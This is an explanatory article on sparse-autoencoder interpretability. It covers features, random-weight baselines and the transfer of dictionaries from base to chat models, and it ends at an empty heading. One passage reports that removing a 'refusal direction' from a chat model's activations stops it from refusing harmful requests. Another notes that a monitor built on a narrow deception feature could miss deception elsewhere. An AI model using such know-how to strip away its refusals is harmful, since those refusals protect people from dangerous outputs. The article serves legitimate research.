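# Telling language-model features shared with human text from features specific to the model

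## What a feature is, and what "shared with human text" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers it computes to make a prediction, and one of their main techniques is to break these numbers into "features", each of which seems to represent one thing, such as French text, an error in a computer program, or a refusal. Models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so many features should match patterns in human writing, and other models trained on similar writing may well have them too. Other features may be specific to one model because of how its developers trained it. Telling the two kinds apart is difficult, partly because "shared with human text" has at least four meanings and partly because the method used to find features also influences the results.

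### Tokens, activations and two kinds of model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers based on that token and the ones before it. The list, or vector, that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation holds 768 numbers in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and thousands in larger models.

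Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The developers then train it further, on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, until it behaves as an assistant, and the result is called a chat model. Since the second stage starts from the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the chat model inherits much of what the base model learned.

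### The sparse autoencoder

A single coordinate of an activation rarely means much. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does limited harm as long as few concepts are present at once. To recover the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network, on the activations.

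Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, cᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The feature is active on a token when fᵢ(x), its feature activation, is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

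The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and b is a learned constant. A feature has two parts, a direction and a rule for when it is active, and features from two models can match in one part but not the other. The set of features an autoencoder has learned is called its dictionary.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = average over tokens of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

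The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Many later autoencoders instead use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *SynthSAEBench* that these autoencoders need no penalty because the selection already makes the result sparse.

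Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (papers call this average L0). About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens.

Both terms of the loss concern only the activations, not what the model then does with them, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well without recovering the model's own structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats good reconstruction and recovery of that structure as separate achievements.

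### Fraction of variance explained

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E means the average over tokens, and x̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 200 between the activations and their mean, and 40 between the activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that returned x̄ for every token would score 0. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries scored at least 0.65.

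Definitions differ between papers, and the choice can change the score a lot. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its average square, so an error that is identical on every token doesn't count. *Llama Scope* (2024) divides by ‖x‖², the squared length of the activation. Suppose the mean activation has squared length 300, and the average squared distance of activations from that mean is 100. An autoencoder that always returns the mean then scores about 0.75 under the *Llama Scope* definition and 0 under the definition above.

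Even with a fixed definition the score can mislead. In some models a few enormous values on particular tokens put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained fraction (1 − FVE) accordingly, with w for the dominant direction's share of the variance:

unexplained in total = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

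For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999, and the autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly. It leaves 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, but that variance is only about a thousandth of the total, so the reported score is 99.96%. Anyone who compares two models by this score needs to know w for both.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run the model over a corpus sample, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, sort the passages from strongest to weakest and read the top of the list. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature they discussed with examples picked from its top 20 texts. For one feature, nearly all the strongest cases were references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. To check whether the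 concept is present when the feature is active, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well roughly a thousand passages that activated the feature fitted the proposed label. They found it much harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

A feature's label is a guess that usually needs revising. One feature in the same study was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, which suggested the label "typo". When the researchers tested other text, the feature stayed inactive on misspellings in ordinary English prose but was active on other faults in code, such as division by zero. They settled on the label "errors in code", without claiming that the feature covers every kind of error.

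Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models now write most labels and also grade them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a grading method in which a model reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the label alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They rate it higher if it predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen text, and higher still if it stays accurate on near misses chosen to make it fail. Whatever its grade, such a label describes a pattern in the texts and does not explain how that pattern came to be in the activations.

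### The question in 2024: the model, or correlations in its data?

By 2024 several researchers worried that sparse autoencoders might be finding correlations in the text that merely pass through the network. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, gave the example of a model whose training text excludes Wikipedia. A researcher then trains an autoencoder on the model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the autoencoder to learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because it helps compress the activations. He would not count it as a feature of the model, because the model was never trained on Wikipedia and so did not learn a direction for that syntax.

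He reports no result for this thought experiment, but his second example shows why the answer would matter. An autoencoder trained on a model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization might yield a "strategic deception" feature when the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games happen to cluster. A monitor built on the narrow feature would miss deception elsewhere. Heimersheim proposed testing whether anyone can tell five real features from an autoencoder apart from five invented ones with similar properties, without looking at the dataset.

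Joseph Bloom, who had trained and published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, saw a difficulty in asking whether an autoencoder's features describe the text or the model. A model learns to predict text by capturing its structure, so if an autoencoder finds a regularity in the data, the model has very likely learned it too, and the feature describes both. The worry is limited to structure that is present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Bloom could not say what observation would reveal such structure.

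Heimersheim's position allows for this. He grants that the model probably uses a concept that is common in its training data, and only denies that the match is exact. Templeton and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity. Their dictionaries almost always had features for chemical elements mentioned often in the text, and lacked features for those mentioned rarely. But the text used to train the autoencoders was nearly the same mixture as the model's pretraining text, so they could not tell which of the two determined how often an element had to be mentioned to get a feature.

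It is therefore more useful to ask what a feature is shared with than to choose between "model" and "data". Each answer calls for a different comparison.

### Four meanings

(a) *The text alone would produce the feature.* A network with random weights still turns the same token into the same starting vector, so its activations preserve some statistics of the text, and an autoencoder can find them there. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" may need no learning. The matching sense of "model-specific" is *learned*, meaning that the feature exists only because training shaped the weights. Heap and colleagues draw this contrast when they call for evaluation metrics that separate learned features from artefacts of the data or the architecture. Common metrics often failed to do this in their comparison with untrained networks. However, a feature found in an untrained network may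 come partly from the architecture as well as from the text.

(b) *The base model already has the feature.* "Model-specific" then means that assistant training created the feature, or changed it so much that it no longer counts as the same one. Researchers look for such features with tools such as crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the activations of two or more models from one shared set of feature activations. The base model is an imperfect stand-in for human text. A recent base model was probably trained on many chatbot transcripts posted online, so it can have features for assistant prose before assistant training.

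(c) *Independently trained models have the feature too.* The opposite is a feature that only one model has, through some accident of its starting point, its data or its developers' choices. Only the training runs have to be independent. The models may have been trained on many of the same web pages, and companies train their assistants to behave in similar ways. Two chat models from different companies can therefore share a feature that neither of their base models has. That feature would count as shared here but as model-specific under (b).

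(d) *The feature is active on human-written text as much as on model-written text.* A "model-specific" feature in this sense is active mainly on model-written text. The test compares the share of tokens on which the feature is active in each kind of text, ideally with topic and format held equal. Otherwise, a feature for bulleted lists will look like a feature for chatbots. The test doesn't measure a feature's origin, since a direction present in every model can still be active almost entirely on chatbot prose.

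### Features that belong to neither

All four meanings assume that the feature exists in the model. It may instead be a product of the dictionary or the corpus sample, as in Heimersheim's Wikipedia case. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text and changed only the seed, the random starting point for training. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be treated as a list of the features the model actually uses.

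Some of the causes are understood. Delisle and Tan trace one to the dominant direction described above. Under a TopK rule, many different groups of features can add up to that direction equally well, and each run settles on a different group. Correlations in the text are another cause. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), where the true features are built in and therefore known, an autoencoder mixed part of one feature's direction into others whenever the features were correlated, but not otherwise. The autoencoder's design also matters. According to the Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, each architecture assumes a particular structure in how a model encodes concepts, so it may detect some concepts and miss others.

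An artefact that exists only because of one seed has no counterpart in a base model, another company's model or an untrained network, so any test that searches for a counterpart will tend to classify it as model-specific. Gaps in a dictionary bias the test in the same direction. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A researcher searching that dictionary for counterparts to another model's borough features would have failed about four times in ten, even though Claude 3 Sonnet knew the boroughs.

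### One feature, four verdicts

In an invented example, a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a chat model and finds a feature whose top 20 texts are all polite refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "Unfortunately, I'm unable to share this". She labels it "polite refusal" and makes the four comparisons. The results below are also invented, but none of them would be surprising.

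| Meaning of "shared" | What she finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The text alone would produce it | The untrained network yields separate features for "sorry" and "unfortunately", and none that covers refusals in different wordings | Model-specific |
| (b) The base model has it | The base model has nearly the same direction, active on rejection letters and declined invitations | Shared |
| (c) Independent models have it | Another company's chat model has a feature that is active on the same passages | Shared |
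| (d) Equally active on human and model text | Active on 1 token in 100,000 of human writing and on 1 in 500 of chatbot replies | Model-specific |

All four verdicts can be correct at once. People refuse politely in writing, a base model learns the pattern from them, other models learn it too, and assistants refuse far more often than letter-writers do. Calling this feature "human" or "model-specific" without naming the comparison would tell a reader almost nothing.

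The verdict under (b) is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose that in the base model the feature is active on the text of a refusal, but in the chat model it is already active at the end of the user's request, before the reply begins. The direction is the same, but the rule for when the feature is active has changed. Comparing directions would lead us to classify the feature as shared, even though comparing its activations on conversations would reveal a difference that assistant training was arguably meant to produce.

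Her label could also be wrong. If every refusal in her corpus sample opens with an apology, and every apology in it belongs to a refusal, she cannot know which of the two the feature tracks. The autoencoder could not have separated them for her. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone gives no reliable way to separate two features that always occur together in the activations. She would need examples of each without the other, and a sample made up only of chat transcripts may contain very few of either kind.

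## Comparison with untrained networks

In sense (a), a feature is shared with human text if the text alone would produce it. To test for this, researchers keep the network's architecture but replace its weights with random numbers, run ordinary text through it, and train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. This network has learned nothing, so whatever the autoencoder finds must come from the text, the architecture or the method. Features of a kind that appears in the trained network but never in random ones probably come from training.

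The comparison leaves more in place than the words "random weights" suggest. "Tuesday" is probably a single token because developers fit a tokeniser's vocabulary to real text, where the word is common. The autoencoder also learns from real text, often hundreds of millions of tokens of it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of human brain responses, accordingly uses random-weight models to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokeniser and the fitted mapping from activations to brain data. (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different control, which keeps the trained network and fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values.)

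### Shuffled weights in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this control on a one-layer transformer. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, so the random network contained the same numbers as the trained one in different places. Any difference in the results then had to come from the arrangement of the weights.

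The shuffled network yielded many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. The trained network had features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would. Their evidence comes mostly from people interpreting features of one very small model, though automatic label scores also distinguished the trained and random versions.

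### The Pythia experiments

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with Pythia, a family of openly published models from 2023. They used five sizes, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders at many layers of each. Every autoencoder saw 100 million tokens of web text, kept 32 features active per token and had 64 features for each coordinate of the activation. They compared the trained model with four altered versions:

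- *Step 0* has the weights the model started with, before any training.
- *Re-randomised including embeddings* replaces every weight with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces. The embeddings, which are the starting vectors for the tokens, are random too, but each token keeps the same vector throughout.
- *Re-randomised excluding embeddings* does the same but keeps the trained embeddings and the trained output matrix.
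- *The noise control* keeps all the trained weights and feeds the network a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that "Tuesday" never looks the same twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters label each one, then grade the labels on marked passages. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the grader rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1.

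The random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control, whose labels did about as well as guessing. The gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in their one-layer model. The fraction of variance explained by the reconstructions was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the noise control. The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, probably because they preserve the size of its weights, which changes a good deal during training.

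Another standard measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. This measure is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

The results held up when the researchers trained some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens and when they varied the dictionary size. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they also trained tiny dictionaries, with two features per coordinate and four active per token. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their labels scored about the same as those from full-sized dictionaries. This casts serious doubt on the label score, because a score that barely changes with a much worse dictionary was unlikely to differ much between trained and untrained networks.

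### Where trained and random networks differ

Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to yield simpler features, and they measured this with token entropy. For one feature, take the passages on which it is most active and let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. Then

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" has entropy 0, and one whose activation is spread over many different tokens has high entropy. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

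The paper shows its averages only in plots, but its appendix gives the values for two randomly sampled features at each of eight layers of the largest model. The averages below are calculated from those sixteen features per version, so they are rough.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean label score | Mean token entropy | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
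| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, random embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Label scores don't distinguish the trained model from the random ones, but the models' entropies differ by a factor of about seven in the later layers. Entropy alone doesn't measure learning either, since the noise control has the highest average entropy. Its features are spread over many tokens because they follow no pattern in the text.

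Heap and colleagues plotted the entropy and label score of every sampled feature. In the random networks, labels generally got worse as entropy rose, but the trained model had some features with both high entropy and good labels. One at layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64 and a label score of 0.90, is active on parts of actresses' names, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

Labels can hide this difference. At layer 12 of a random network, one feature was labeled "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". The feature's top passages all contain the word "hand", most of them in the phrase "on the other hand". Its entropy is 0.03 and its label scores 0.92. Anyone who read only the label and the score would probably have thought the network had learned it.

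### How a random network passes on the structure of text

That a random network yields readable features at all is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, activations with only two coordinates, and one layer that multiplies each vector by this random matrix:

W = [ 0.5  −1.2 ; 0.8  0.3 ]

| Token | Vector going in | Vector coming out |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.8) |
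| "Tuesday" | (0, 1) | (−1.2, 0.3) |
| "the" | (−1, −1) | (0.7, −1.1) |

The matrix has moved all three vectors, but every "Tuesday" still lands in the same place, away from the other two. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature with the rule

f(x) = ReLU(−1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂)

This gives 1.53 on "Tuesday", −0.36 on "cat" and −1.17 on "the". ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the feature is active only on "Tuesday", and the label "active only on 'Tuesday'" would get a perfect score. The same construction works for the other two tokens, so three features can describe a two-coordinate space with only one active at a time.

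This still holds when the input includes some context. If the layer below has mixed a tenth of "the" into a following "cat", the input vector is (0.9, −0.1) and the output vector is (0.57, 0.69). The "cat" feature then activates at 0.84 instead of 0.89, and the other two stay at zero.

Heap and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list of numbers that are mostly near zero, the columns of D are directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

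Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions and the noise but not the sparse list z. An autoencoder that could have recovered z before the multiplication has a fair chance of recovering it afterwards, as long as W doesn't bring the directions too close together.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, for which there is no such simple argument. To study these, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. They did the same with structureless Gaussian noise. Before this step, autoencoders could describe the artificial data far more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. So a random network may itself create sparse structure, which would come from the architecture and not from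 the text. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or sparse structure already present in the text matters more in language models. But sparse structure alone is apparently not enough to make features readable, because labels did no better than chance in the noise control, where tokens had no consistent vectors.

The explanation also depends on particular words being rare and each carrying some meaning, so that the sparse parts of the input are already things a person can name. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the record of a game, so a random network has less interpretable structure to pass on.

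### What follows from similar scores

People have sometimes taken the Pythia result to mean that sparse autoencoders find features of the data and not of the model. That conclusion needs more than the experiment supplies. Written out, the argument goes:

1. A network with random weights has learned nothing from text.
2. Autoencoders get similar average scores on random and trained networks.
3. Therefore a high average score is no evidence that training produced the features.
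4. The features in the trained network are of the same kind as those in the random one.
5. Therefore the features in the trained network come from the text.

One of the random versions keeps the trained embeddings, so it has learned something, contrary to the opening premise. But the version with random embeddings scores about as well, so the conclusion about average scores still follows. If 60% of learned features and 60% of unlearned ones had labels scoring above 0.9, a score above 0.9 would not change the probability that a feature was learned.

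The conclusion about where the trained network's features come from holds only if the two networks have the same kind of features, and the entropy results are evidence against that. Two dictionaries can have the same average score even if one consists of single words and the other contains many patterns that no single word accounts for. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They claim only that average label scores don't show whether a given autoencoder has found any. In the version of their paper presented at ICLR 2026, they ask researchers to run randomised baselines routinely and to develop measures of how abstract a feature is.

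A random network also computes something. It preserves the sparse structure of its input and perhaps amplifies it, and Heap and colleagues note that an autoencoder that finds single-token features there may be describing that computation correctly. This is a fair defence of the autoencoder, which was never designed to find only what training had produced. It doesn't make the score evidence of learning, because if it is right, an accurate label shows only that a pattern is easy to describe.

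Other measures do separate trained from untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual coordinates of activations, without an autoencoder, and repeats the search on models with random weights. There, the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.61 for Qwen 3.5-4B, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B and from 0.84 to 0.68 for Mistral 7B. In the random Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold of 0.75. In the random Mistral model, 11 did, and a separate unsupervised search returned one feature, which was active on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The random scores stay above 0.5 because similar token vectors remain similar after a random projection, much as in the worked example. Each architecture had only one random version, so we can't tell how much these figures vary from one set of random weights to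 another.

### Testing one feature at a time

A researcher who wants to judge a particular feature, such as the "polite refusal" feature from the earlier example, needs a different test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general method, which is to build many null models that keep the architecture but destroy the mechanism in question, apply the same interpretability method to each, and compare the real result with the null results. A null model can have fully random weights, a single re-initialised block, or the weights of a partly trained checkpoint. The last two could be more informative for a single feature, because they might show which part of the network or which stage of training the feature depends on.

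The recipe needs a number that describes how well one feature matches anything in a random network. An obvious choice is

mᵢ = maxⱼ corr(fᵢ, gⱼ)

where fᵢ is the activation of the trained network's feature over a long text, and the gⱼ are the activations of all the random network's features over the same text. If mᵢ is close to 1, the text and the architecture are enough to produce the feature's activation pattern. They may still not be the whole reason for it in the trained network, where learning could have produced the same pattern by another route.

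A low value is harder to interpret, because many features lack a counterpart even in a second dictionary for the same network, as Paulo and Belrose found. The researcher therefore has to train two dictionaries on the same random network and measure how often their features match. Only a feature that matches much less well than this baseline is a candidate for having been learned, and even then it may be an artifact of its own dictionary.

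There are also many features to test. Each of Heap and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia-6.9B holds 262,144 features, 64 for each of the 4,096 coordinates in the model's activations. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would label about 2,600 of them as learned even if none were. The null models also take a lot of computing. The experiments on this model took about 70 hours per version on one graphics processor. Getting a p-value as low as 0.01 requires at least 99 random versions, which would take more than nine months at that rate.

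*Language, Not Code Abstraction* calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". A permutation test shuffles the data until no relation remains, whereas a random network still responds to the text systematically. Even a very small p-value would show only that training adds something to the feature. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires intervening on the activations.

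### Token and n-gram baselines

Another check, which takes much less computation, keeps the trained network but removes the context. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 each token in its vocabulary separately, with only the start-of-text marker before it, and recorded which features of Joseph Bloom's published autoencoders became active. At layer 8 of 12, 76% of the features were activated by at least one token. They estimated that between 35% and 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

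They attribute this to the imbalance of ordinary text, in which some short sequences occur millions of times as often as others. The autoencoder's loss is averaged over tokens, so reconstructing the frequent cases well reduces it most. A minority of features at this layer did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and on inspection these had more interesting meanings. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer designs. Even an autoencoder that rewards consistency between neighbouring tokens still has to reconstruct each token's activation separately, which favours surface features. The paper proposes learning features from longer chunks of text instead.

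Dooms and Wilhelm proposed to give the autoencoder the token for free:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + vₜ

Here vₜ is a learned vector that depends only on the current token t, so the features need to reconstruct only what cannot be predicted from the token. In these autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token, and reconstruction was as good as in ordinary autoencoders with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of feature complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for the TopK design. The rating covered only 20 features per autoencoder and was reported as preliminary.

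Unlike the Pythia averages, the check gives a result for each feature, but that result isn't conclusive under (a). Dooms and Wilhelm ran the trained network, so a feature that responds to lone tokens may still be learned. For example, a feature that is active on all seven days of the week would respond to "Tuesday" alone, but nothing in a network with random embeddings would group the seven words, so it would be more likely to yield separate features for them.

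Token entropy can mislead in the same direction. A feature that is active on "the" only in mathematical prose has an entropy of zero, although the network must use context to recognize that the prose is mathematical. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Such features tend to merge in small dictionaries. One feature in their small dictionary was active whenever a word began with the separate token "P", like the features a random network produces. Larger dictionaries split it into many "P" features for different contexts, with different effects on the model's predictions. A researcher who had only the small dictionary could easily have attributed all these features to the text.

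## Reconstructing a chat model with features learned from its base model

Sense (b) calls for a comparison with the base model, which is already trained. In the simplest version, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations, run it on the chat model's activations, and compute the fraction of variance explained. They then compare this score with that of an autoencoder trained on the chat model. If the two scores are close, the base dictionary "transfers", and researchers often conclude that the chat model inherited its features from the base model, and so from human text. This conclusion assumes that a good reconstruction means the two models share features, and that the base model learned those features from human writing.

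### Early results

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on the chat version, then used each to reconstruct activations from both models. They used the Pile, a large collection of mostly human writing, and excluded activations with extreme lengths, which made up less than 1% of the total. The last column gives the model's average prediction error (loss) when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

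| Autoencoder | Model | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss (without replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 95 | 1.63 (1.51) |
| Chat | Base | 52.6% | 72 | 1.79 (1.51) |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 101 | 1.78 (1.70) |
| Base | Chat | 60.9% | 126 | 1.80 (1.70) |

The base dictionary transferred almost perfectly by the prediction measure. Setting the activation to zero would have raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and both dictionaries avoided about 99% of that increase. But Kissane and colleagues concede that zeroing the activation is an unrealistic baseline, and almost any reasonable reconstruction does well against it. The base dictionary explained eight percentage points less of the variance than the chat dictionary, even though it used a quarter more features per token.

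The chat dictionary did even worse on the base model, losing more than 15 points. If assistant training kept every base feature and added a few, we would expect the chat dictionary to reconstruct the base model well, unless it was too small to include all the old features.

The researchers also tested both dictionaries on replies that the chat model wrote to about 50 instructions. The chat dictionary explained 54% of the variance and the base dictionary 50%. Both were trained on the Pile, which isn't a collection of assistant conversations, so the gap may be small because both lack features for assistant behaviour.

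Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during assistant training. Another study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, also found that the result depends on the model and how it was fine-tuned. It suggests that some of Gemma 2B's features may still transfer despite the poor overall score. This is plausible because training could rotate the whole activation space without adding any concepts, and the old dictionary would still fail.

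### Separating the model from the text

When researchers apply a base dictionary to an assistant's conversations, both the model and the text differ from those used to train the dictionary. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these two changes separately. They used base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Their base autoencoders had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, and were trained on two billion tokens of general text. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's exchanges with chatbots.

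Running the base model on conversations instead of general text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3% (these appear to be percentage points). About two thirds of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from assistant training. Autoencoders trained on the chat models and on conversations did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models, although they had seen only a quarter as many tokens.

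### The same dictionary with different features active

Transfer could work simply because the two models compute nearly the same activations. *Feature Drift* offers another explanation, which is that training changes when the old features are active. To test it, the researchers ran both models on identical general text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Depending on the layer, the median model had between 13% and 17% of such tokens. On these they computed two ratios:

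explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = features active in both models / features active in either

In both formulas, the features and the reconstruction x̂ come from the base dictionary. The explained ratio, which uses averages over tokens, was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, the two models shared between about 18 and 67.

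The paper reports no baseline for the low overlap. An arbitrary shift in the activations as large as the change between the models would also reduce the overlap, because weak features can drop out of the top 100 after any small change to an activation. An explained ratio of 0.7 also means that the error is 70% as large as the change between the models, so the chat model could still contain something new.

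The paper's evidence on refusals is stronger. Earlier work found a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken just before the reply. Removing it stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues picked the 64 base-dictionary features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. They did the same with the 64 features that best separated the requests in the base model, only five of which were also in the first set.

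Removing the first combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing the second reduced it to about 70%. Adding the first combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the second made it refuse fewer than 5%. This resembles the changed activation rule in the "polite refusal" example.

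It doesn't show that refusal consists only of old features, though. The better combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for about 26% of the direction's squared length (0.51²), and some of the rest may be new. The inputs also differed slightly, since each request was placed inside the conversation template for the chat model but followed by a line break for the base model.

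A base dictionary can reconstruct a concept that assistant training created. Suppose the dictionary has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new concept has direction (0.71, 0.71). The dictionary reconstructs it perfectly by activating both features at 0.71. We could define this concept as one new feature or as a new combination of two old ones, and the reconstruction score is perfect either way. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions can approximate many more new concepts like this, so good transfer can't rule them out.

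### Why the average hides exceptions

Even a new feature that the old dictionary can't reconstruct at all may barely affect the score. Suppose the feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and carries 5% of the variance there, and that variance is equal across tokens. Missing it lowers the total by

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percentage points. A score of 80% would become 79.995%. If the gap of about 9% in *Feature Drift* is in percentage points, it has room for 1,800 such features, as long as their losses simply add up. The gap could equally come from small errors in thousands of old features.

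The average is far more sensitive to activations of extreme length. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base dictionary scored 61% without these activations and 32% with them, though they made up only about 0.2% of tokens. Most fell on start-of-text markers and line breaks. Kissane and colleagues fixed most of the problem by training the base autoencoder on another five million tokens from the chat model, which raised the score to 65%. The two averages alone could easily lead a researcher to give more weight to formatting markers than to a new feature for refusals.

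### The persona selection model

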